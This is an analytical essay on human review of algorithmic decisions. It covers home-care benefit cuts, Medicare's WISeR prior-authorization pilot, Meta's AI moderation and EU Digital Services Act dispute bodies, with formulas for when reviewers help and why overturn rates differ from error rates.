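| How to answer | "Call, write or ask someone to do it for you by 14 June. We will send your full file within five days. This adviser can help you free of charge." | "Tell us in your own words what the post meant. This form works while your account is paused." |
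| Who decides | "A hearing officer who had no part in this decision and can change your hours." | "A trained moderator who reads your language and has not seen the case before." |
| Interim protection | "If you appeal, you keep 40 hours until the officer rules. You won't have to repay them if you lose, unless you gave false information." | "The rest of your account stays visible. You can download everything in it." |

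Both notices would also explain where to go after losing the appeal, such as a court or, in the EU, a dispute settlement body.

The promise about repayment addresses a problem in Arkansas, where people who appealed within ten days could keep their hours of care during the appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas warned them that they would owe the state for the extra care if they lost, and someone on a low income might give up a good case to avoid that debt. The hearing officer's power to change the hours addresses a problem in Idaho, where a successful appeal could send a person back to the manager who had turned them down.

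| Step | Home care | Instagram account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 30 days before the cut | As soon as the pause begins |
| First check by a person | Before the notice goes out | Within 24 hours of the pause |
| Time to appeal | 30 days | Six months |
| Decision on the appeal | Within 45 days | Within 7 days |
| If the operator misses the deadline | Hours stay the same | Account reopens, unless a person has confirmed a serious threat |
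| Final effect | Cut begins 14 days after a ruling against her | Permanent ban only after a person has decided on it |

No study has tested these periods, and an oversight body should adjust them once it knows how long people need to answer and what the reviews cost. Whether a person is heard before or after the decision takes effect matters more than the exact number of days. The state can hear the woman before cutting her hours, because paying for 12 extra hours a week for a couple of months does limited harm, while cutting them wrongly could injure her. A platform can't always wait, because a real threat may lead to violence the next day, so it acts first and makes the restriction easy to reverse.

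If the post had been like the one with the bullseye over the journalist's face, the first moderator to check it would have closed the whole account before the user could appeal. Within the same 24 hours, Meta should also send the journalist a notice explaining what it decided and how to challenge it, and the journalist shouldn't have to know anyone at Meta to get one.

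## Can human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Both model notices, for home care and for the Instagram account, rely on a person to check the machine's decision. The check helps only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce, which is hard when the machine is usually right.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct decisions. That removes 30 errors and adds 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. The table shows the same reviewer working with a worse machine and a better one.

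| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 35 | 70% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 90% | 88.5% |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 98% | 93.7% |

If the machine gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those and spoils a share *s* of the rest, review raises accuracy only if

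*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

This reviewer does more good than harm only if the machine gets more than one decision in seven wrong. A reviewer who was useful when the operator bought the machine can therefore start doing harm once an upgrade makes the machine more accurate, even if the reviewer is no worse at the job.

An operator can make the same reviewer more useful by sending them only the decisions most likely to be wrong. If a machine denies 200 requests for treatment and 80 of those denials are mistakes, the reviewer rightly reverses 24 and wrongly reverses 6. That is a clear gain, though 56 patients still go without treatment they should have had. A reviewer who leans towards approval can also do some good even while lowering accuracy, because approving a needless scan usually does less harm than refusing a necessary operation.

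### What 41 policies took for granted

Governments rarely check whether their reviewers meet this condition. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 documents from around the world that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. They included 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores used in American courts and child protection.

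Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines this precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant evidence.

Green first finds that most research suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges overruled defendants' risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score. Explanations didn't reliably help. In some experiments, people who saw an explanation trusted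 the algorithm more even when it was wrong.

Green traces part of the problem to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. An organisation usually automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, then asks the same staff to notice when the machine is wrong, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

His second finding is that a policy promising human oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and gives its owners someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the system's three suppliers also blamed the people using it. The detectives had made a mistake, but they hadn't chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

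Green's criticism is about case reviewers. He doesn't extend it to oversight bodies, and his own remedy depends on one.

### Experiments on reviewers

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine's bad advice despite evidence against it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment that measured the second form in 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggested grade was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

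Officials don't necessarily trust a machine more than a colleague. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, while other information cast doubt on the prediction. In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from a person or a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

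The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can learn to be wary, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Selective adherence poses a different problem from ordinary deference, because reviewers who share a machine's prejudice will be the least likely to notice it.

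For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or was built to be fair. Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. Those who used the fair system made less gender-biased choices, though their own prejudices still had an effect. Using a fairer model therefore reduced discrimination more than human oversight did. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on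 when to overrule the AI.

Even trained reviewers may miss AI's mistakes. In a randomised trial from 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half saw correct advice from a language model, and half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial was small and used written cases, but it tested the kind of reviewer regulators hope for, a qualified professional who has learned about AI's faults.

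### When people do improve decisions

Call-screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overruling a score could require a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of the errors.

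The screeners had information that the score did not fully capture, including what the caller had told them. Idaho's staff could likewise consider needs that the formula had missed, and they raised 62% of the home-care budgets they reviewed. A reviewer who sees only the machine's inputs and its answer has much less information for catching mistakes.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI on their own, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

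The machine can also help by directing reviewers' attention. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, an AI sorted scans by risk. One radiologist read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk one. According to results published in 2025, this arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan without AI, and it required 44% fewer readings. Because the trial compared this arrangement with radiologists working without AI, it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. But it suggests that reviewers should spend more time on some cases than on others.

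These results suggest that Green's conclusion is slightly too broad. People can catch a machine's mistakes when they have relevant information that it lacks. The policies he surveyed rarely address whether reviewers have such information.

### Green's alternative

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, which he thinks include police use of facial recognition. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances, and whether the algorithm is accurate, fair, well tested and open to inspection.

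| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If the agency plans to have people work with the algorithm, it would have to test the two together. Green suggests testing members of the public in a laboratory first, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would do the work. After launch, the agency would track when staff overrule the algorithm and whether they do so more often for one ethnic group than another.

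In the second stage, the agency would publish its case and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required this for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report on what a tool does and how they will control it, and the city council discusses the report in public before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the existing system of publishing proposed rules and answering comments.

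This would have given Amsterdam's councillors a much earlier say on the welfare-fraud model. But a public procedure doesn't fix a bad algorithm. After a court barred Arkansas's home-care method, the state readopted it through a formal rule. Green's demand for evidence therefore protects people more than the vote does, because it gives those who vote something to examine.

One weakness of Green's proposal is that it leaves the decision to people when the evidence is uncertain, though Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased. A fair test should compare the existing practice, the algorithm alone, and the algorithm with reviewers.

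### Medicare's experiment with clinician review

WISeR is a large example of the kind of human review that Green criticises. Traditional Medicare used to require advance approval for only a short list of services. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have also needed it for other services, including steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulator implants and skin substitutes for wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, hired a private company in each state to review the requests with AI. Doctors may treat a patient without requesting approval, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, as National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) explains. The programme excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay.

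A licensed clinician must review every denial. Hanson (2026) adds in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS can also audit contractors, fine them or remove them for improper denials.

The difficulty is that CMS pays each company a share of what the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls "averted expenses". The calculation uses requests that never led to a paid claim. A consultant quoted by Think Global Health puts the share at potentially 20%, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, gives a figure of up to 25%.

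Suppose a contractor wrongly denies a $10,000 procedure and its share is 20%. It earns $2,000 unless the doctor or patient persists until Medicare pays, and it earns nothing if it approves the request. If one denied patient in ten appeals, and eight in ten of those win, the contractor keeps $1,840 on average. CMS also cuts the pay of contractors with poor quality scores, as Hanson notes. If the cut were 10%, the contractor would still keep $1,656. But the cut would also apply to its other earnings, so it would be a stronger deterrent than this single case implies.

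CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The warning appears in records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency. It doesn't prove that money led any clinician to deny a request, but a reviewer working under such a company's production targets is hardly neutral.

### Reading the Texas approval rate

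The most widely quoted evidence on WISeR's reviewers comes from Texas. AASM, a professional society for sleep medicine, reports that 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after human review. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis that EFF used in its lawsuit. Private Medicare Advantage plans approve 92% nationally. A lower rate under WISeR is not surprising in itself, since those plans cover many kinds of care and CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste.

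The rise from 62% to 84% is harder to interpret. The software may have approved 62 of every 100 requests, and clinicians may then have approved 22 of the other 38. In that case, human review made a great difference. Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care, which is consistent with this reading.

But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62% as officials' estimate of the share of requests approved on the doctor's first try. If clinicians had already signed off on denying the other 38 of every 100 requests, as CMS's rules require, then 22 of those 38 denials were reversed on a second review. The clinicians may have missed the software's mistakes, or doctors may have sent incomplete files the first time. CMS could settle the question by publishing the software's output, the clinician's first decision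 and the final result for each request.

Cohere's software can influence a denial even if it never recommends one. A clinician who knows that the system automatically approves straightforward requests may assume that any request it refers for human review has a problem.

### Backlogs and warning letters

In the first three months, from January to March, CMS sent letters of complaint to four of the six contractors. Most of the complaints had little to do with the quality of the AI. EFF's lawsuit made the letters public in October. The table draws on Hanson.

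| Contractor | CMS's complaint | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when its deadline was three | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a late start and technical faults that it said did not affect clinical review |
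| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working on 5 February, a month after it was due | None in the released records |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. Virtix later faced corrective action too, but the law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that CMS's findings concerned the company's operations, not the accuracy of its AI. Meeting deadlines matters to patients, but a contractor could answer every request on time and still deny requests it should have approved.

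An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had been getting a spinal injection every quarter for years. This time he had to make the trip twice and spent ten hours on the road.

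In May, the GAO concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before the programme took effect. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the companies must obtain the clinician's review, but neither shows how carefully anyone reads a denial.

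### The case for WISeR

Medicare pays for a lot of questionable care. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of its spending in 2024, and the average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200, according to figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they have a financial interest in treating people, just as the contractors have one in refusing. Checking a request beforehand should also be quicker than auditing bills afterwards, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Under a CMS scheme due to start in Washington in July, doctors who win approval for at least 90% of ten or more requests can become exempt from review, as National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) describes.

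The programme has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% more in the WISeR states than elsewhere, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Services that didn't need approval showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

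Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed, since some patients would still have been waiting when the study ended in June. In other cases, doctors may never have requested care because they expected a refusal or didn't want the paperwork. Even perfect reviewers would miss any harm this caused, because they see only the requests that doctors submit.

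Congress hasn't stopped the programme. A House committee voted in June to bar its funding, but the bill stalled. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up a repeal, with the parties on opposite sides. WISeR was still running at the start of December 2026 under temporary funding that expires on 11 December. The House passed a separate reform of prior authorization on 2 December, but *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access* (News India Times, 2026) describes it as covering Medicare Advantage, not traditional Medicare.

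### Meta's claim that AI does better

CMS presents human review as a safeguard against AI, while Meta argues that AI can do better than its human moderators. In March 2026, Meta introduced more advanced AI moderation on Facebook and Instagram while making deep cuts to its staff. A spokesperson said that in tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more violations.

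*The Guardian*, however, reported in November that Meta employees described "skeleton teams" after layoffs that had cut some groups by half or two-thirds. They also warned that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and quickly removes legitimate posts whose authors have few ways to appeal. Meta replied that users can appeal, and denied any political bias.

Both sides could be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that human moderators get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. The AI gets 8% wrong in English, which makes up 90% of posts, and 15% wrong in all other languages. Its overall error rate is 8.7%, 13% lower than the moderators', but people who post in other languages face 50% more mistakes than they did under human moderators.

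Meta's percentage also does not account for the number of decisions. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but Meta uses it to make more than about 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes rises. That might explain why some users notice more wrongful removals even if each decision has become more reliable.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it is not conclusive, because the count depends on which takedowns the group learns about, some of these accounts may have broken the rules, and the period began before the March change.

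A convincing test would give the same random sample of posts to the AI and to moderators with enough time to do the job well. Independent judges would then decide each case without knowing who had made which decision. Meta should publish the error rates by language, subject and type of mistake, with the number of posts behind each. It should also publish how often moderators rightly and wrongly reverse the AI, since the accuracy of each working alone doesn't show how well they perform together.

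If the AI is better than its moderators, Meta shouldn't have them recheck everything. By the company's own count, about 9% of enforcement actions on Facebook are mistakes, which is below the one in seven needed for the reviewer at the start of this section to be useful. Users probably contest wrongful removals more often than correct ones, so a reviewer of the same ability could do more good on appeals. The employees' warning about appeals is therefore especially important, because cutting staff there removes people from the work where they can help most.

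### What a useful review requires

Reviewers need enough time to check each decision. A clinician who checks 200 denials in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, hardly enough to open and read a medical file. An oversight body should ask how many decisions each reviewer handles and how long each one takes, and treat very short review times as a sign that the machine is deciding alone. Tight deadlines shorten reviews further unless the operator hires enough staff. A company under pressure to clear 459 overdue cases has a strong reason to approve the software's suggestions quickly.

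Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the machine. For a disputed denial, they could call the patient's doctor, and for a disputed post, they could ask a moderator who knows the local slang. They should look at the case and note a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which prompting people in this way improved results. This step takes longer, and in one of those experiments people disliked the designs that worked best, so operators may be tempted to drop it. Operators could reserve it for denials and other decisions that do serious harm if wrong.

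Reviewers can correct the machine's mistakes only if they have the authority to change the result. They should be able to reverse a decision without risking their bonus or job, and to report a pattern of errors to someone who can pause the system. The American judges had full authority and still often made matters worse, so reviewers should record their reasons for overruling the machine, and the operator should check whether those decisions turned out well.

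Reviewers should be paid the same whether they approve or refuse. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are already paid in a similar way, since CMS covers the cost of their reviews. Supporters of WISeR could object that a flat fee gives a company no reason to look for waste. CMS could then add a bonus for accuracy that counts wrongful denials as well as wrongful approvals.

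Such a bonus requires a way to measure accuracy. The operator, or preferably the oversight body, can mix test cases with known answers into a reviewer's work. Some should contain wrong machine outputs, to measure how often the reviewer corrects them, and others right outputs, to measure how often the reviewer wrongly changes them. If a team corrects 60 of 200 wrong outputs and changes 10 of 200 right ones, its rates are 30% and 5%, with margins of error of about 6 and 3 percentage points. The body can put these rates into the formula above to estimate whether review is helping. Old cases work well because the test result doesn't affect a waiting patient, but they must look like new ones, or reviewers will take more care with them than with real cases. The body still needs random audits to find out how often the machine is wrong, because test cases measure only the reviewers.

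## How can a small body supervise millions of decisions?

On Hendrix's podcast *The Sunday Show* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek said that Facebook had made about 300,000 decisions to remove content since the conversation began. An oversight body with a few dozen staff can't recheck decisions at that rate. It can pick a few cases and treat its rulings as precedents, decide large numbers of appeals, or audit the system as a whole.

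| Method | Example | What it does well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent cases | The Oversight Board | Settles what a vague rule means | How often the same mistake happens |
| Appeals in volume | Dispute settlement bodies in the EU | Reviews decisions for the people they affect | Anyone who doesn't complain |
| Systemic audit | Obermeyer and colleagues' study of care management | Measures error rates and unequal effects | Rare faults, and anything the auditors didn't think to measure |

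### Douek's case against reviewing post by post

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that regulators and scholars wrongly picture moderation as a kind of court system, in which a platform writes rules, moderators apply them to one post after another, and unhappy users appeal. People who think this way try to make platforms accountable by giving each user more notice, reasons and appeals, and Douek calls the result "accountability theatre".

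Douek argues, in part, that a platform making millions of decisions will always make mistakes, so it has to choose which kind it would rather make and how many to accept. In her earlier article *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she described platforms moving from a "posts-as-trumps" approach towards balancing interests across the whole system. An appeal can reverse a single mistake without changing the balance that led to it.

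The company also makes many of the important choices before anyone posts anything. It decides what its classifiers look for, how widely its algorithms spread a post and which fact-checkers it relies on. It may also act against accounts because of how they behave together. In an organised harassment campaign, each message may be harmless by itself, so a reviewer who sees only one may think the platform was wrong to remove it.

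Complaints also give a skewed view of a platform's mistakes. Douek cites an Oversight Board report in which appeals from people who had lost their own posts outnumbered appeals against other people's posts by 20 to one. People care more about their own posts, so the ratio doesn't mean Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. In some cases nobody complains at all. Before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, many of the relevant conversations took place in private groups whose members had no wish to report each other.

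Douek proposes that platforms publish annual plans for enforcing their rules, submit to audits, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who lobby governments or pursue growth. An appeal might correct a decision that a lobbyist had influenced, but separating the staff could prevent the interference, including in cases that nobody would have appealed.

### What a single case can show

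In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Kate Klonick, a law professor who has written about the Oversight Board's creation, agrees that moderation is a system and that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she argues that individual decisions are part of that system. For example, moderators' decisions on user-reported posts feed back into the automated filters.

A complaint can also reveal a fault that random sampling would probably miss. Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts, including 1,000 pictures from health campaigns that its rules allow. A random sample of 3,000 removals has about a 74% chance of containing none of those pictures. If it did contain one, the auditor would probably record an ordinary mistake and not investigate further. A user who explains what the picture was for gives the platform something specific to look for. The Oversight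 Board's breast cancer case, which began with a user's complaint, led Meta to improve how its systems read text on images.

But a fix prompted by one case can be too narrow. In March 2025, a user in Poland challenged Facebook's removal of an image of someone examining himself for testicular cancer. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), Meta's exception for self-examination should have protected the image. Someone would have to sample Meta's removals of medical pictures to find out how often it still makes this mistake.

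Klonick warns that audits and compliance reports can also become theatre. She cites Ethan Bernstein's research in a factory, which found that watching people more closely can make them hide what they do. A platform might likewise take extra care over the decisions it expects auditors to check. An oversight body can reduce this risk by drawing its sample after the platform has made its decisions.

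Her most serious worry is about Douek's plan for a government agency to supervise the "quality" of moderation. Nobody has defined quality, and the agency would influence speech at the stage least visible to the public. This is a strong objection to giving a government that power. It is weaker against an independent body that only measures how accurately a platform applies its own published rules, although vague rules would still leave auditors room to impose their own views.

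Douek herself says that an individual error may be "the canary in the coal mine" for a wider failure. She and Klonick therefore disagree mainly about how much regulation should rely on individual cases, and less about whether those cases are useful.

### How Article 21 works

The EU has adopted the volume method on a large scale. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, users can ask a private dispute settlement body to review a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or reject a report. They are still entitled to a statement of reasons, and they can still complain to the platform and go to court.

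Each body needs certification from the regulator in its own EU country. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* sets out the conditions. A body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and have expertise in at least one type of illegal content or platform rule. It must publish fair rules of procedure, and its members' pay can't depend on who wins. Certification lasts up to five years, and the regulator can withdraw it earlier. The Commission lists nine certified bodies, and users may choose any that covers their platform and language.

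Users pay little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays all the fees. Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit body certified in Ireland, charges the platform for each dispute it decides and sets the fee to cover its costs.

The bodies' decisions don't bind anyone. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith, but they can refuse to carry out a decision. They must publish the share of decisions they implement. The Act also lists implementing these decisions among the ways very large platforms can reduce the risks their services pose to society, which gives regulators a reason to ask about refusals.

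Far more disputes end inside the platforms than reach outside bodies. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. If internal complaints arrived at a steady rate over the two years, there was about one outside dispute for every 23,000 internal complaints.

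### Winning by default

When Appeals Centre Europe accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor. The table draws on the 2025 report and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The reports cover periods that overlap by five months, so their totals can't be added.

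| | November 2024 to August 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,565 | 10,285 |
| For the user by default | 52% | 72% |
| For the user after review | 25% | 17% |
| For the platform after review | 23% | 12% |
| Share of reviewed decisions that went to the user | About 52% | 59% |

Users won 88% of all the decisions in the later period, but Appeals Centre Europe had seen the content in only 28% of them. The platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% of these cases, if they had made no mistake in any of the default decisions, to 88%, if they had made one in all of them. Nobody can narrow that range from the record, because a default decision contains no finding about what the user did.

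The results also depend heavily on the type of dispute.

| Dispute, April 2025 to March 2026 | Eligible disputes | Decided after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a post up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Appeals Centre Europe can more easily review posts that platforms leave up, because its staff can follow the user's link. For suspended accounts, staff depend on the platform to supply the content. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram. Platforms won about two thirds of the few suspension disputes that the centre could review. Those disputes may not be typical, though, since a platform may find it easiest to produce the evidence when the violation is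 obvious.

Platforms sometimes told the body that they couldn't locate the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. In other cases they argued that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, a reading the body disputes.

Appeals Centre Europe's request may also be part of the problem. It asks for the last post that allegedly broke the rules, but most of these accounts were accused of breaking rules about accounts, not about a type of post. If a platform bans someone for many small violations, or for acting together with other accounts, the last post won't explain the ban, and a reviewer would need the account's history. This supports Douek's view that a single post is often the wrong thing to examine. It doesn't excuse the platforms, because a company that can't show a reviewer why it closed an account probably can't explain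 it to the user either.

Without default decisions, a platform could end any dispute by ignoring it. Even with them, the penalty is weak when the ruling isn't binding. The platform may owe a fee, but it avoids a finding on whether the ban was fair and can leave the account closed. A stronger rule would require the platform to reopen the account until it supplies the material, unless a person has confirmed a serious threat.

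### What happens after a ruling

Eder, Russo and colleagues wrote *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* for the DSA Observatory, a research project on the Act. The paper compares the published reports of five dispute bodies. Two of its five writers work for User Rights, a Berlin dispute body included in the comparison, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so all five have an interest in the system's success.

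User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1% of those in which it reviewed the substance. It decided 66% of the cases that required restricted content from a platform without the information it had asked for, and nearly all of these decisions favoured the user.

User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start, and in 35.8% of its completed cases the platform corrected its own decision before any ruling. One platform did this in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. An early correction is usually the best result for a user, because it takes less time and changes the platform's decision.

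Rulings often don't change what platforms do. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in about 90% of cases and Meta in about 13%, including cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

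Its chief executive argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) that the rulings still matter because together they reveal recurring problems. His organisation gave the European Commission examples from the three groups for a report on risks to society. One group, digiQ, had submitted mostly hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. That gives a regulator good reason to examine moderation in Slovak, but the examination would help the people those posts attack only if the platforms then acted.

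### Do fee-funded bodies gain from more disputes?

A body that earns a fee for each dispute has an incentive to attract more disputes. The ban on tying pay to outcomes doesn't remove this incentive. Because users choose the body, one with a reputation for siding with them may attract more disputes, and more fees, than a stricter one.

Default decisions add to the worry because they take little work. Suppose a full review costs a body €150 and a default €20. With 28% full reviews and 72% defaults, the average cost is about €56. If the body charges that amount for every dispute, it breaks even overall, losing €94 on each full review and gaining €36 on each default. It would lose money if platforms started sending the content, because more disputes would then get full reviews.

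Appeals Centre Europe doesn't appear to act on this incentive. It publicly presses platforms to supply content, rejects nearly half of the disputes it receives as ineligible, and sided with the platform in 41% of the cases it reviewed. User Rights sides with users more often, but it handles different cases, so the difference doesn't prove bias. Regulators could test for bias by sending the same 200 disputes to several bodies and comparing the results. They could also require a lower fee for defaults.

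Eder and colleagues argue that a platform can save on fees by moderating better, since fewer users will then go to a dispute body. It can also save on fees by not telling users that these bodies exist, and Appeals Centre Europe complains that all the platforms it covers need to do more to inform users.

### Why an overturn rate isn't an error rate

An overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that a reviewer or appeal body reverses. It depends on which decisions people contest as well as on how many are wrong. Let *e* be the share of all decisions that are wrong, and let *q* be how many times more likely people are to contest a wrong decision than a right one. If the appeal body never makes a mistake, then

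Overturn rate = (*e* × *q*) / (*e* × *q* + 1 − *e*)

Very different platforms can have the same overturn rate.

| Share of all decisions that are wrong | How many times likelier people are to contest a wrong one | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |

The overturn rate can also change without any change in the quality of moderation. Suppose the platform in the top row adds a one-tap appeal button. More people with weak cases appeal, and *q* falls from 49 to 20. The overturn rate drops from 50% to 29%, although the platform makes as many mistakes as before. For the same reason, the Commission's figure of 30% for internal complaints doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong.

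The mix of complainants matters too. In the Oversight Board report that Douek cited, hardly anyone appealed against other people's posts. At Appeals Centre Europe, 39% of eligible disputes were about other people's posts, and 16% came from people trying to restore their own. Much of the difference comes from organisations that file disputes in bulk. The three civil society groups account for about half of the reviewed decisions on posts that platforms had left up.

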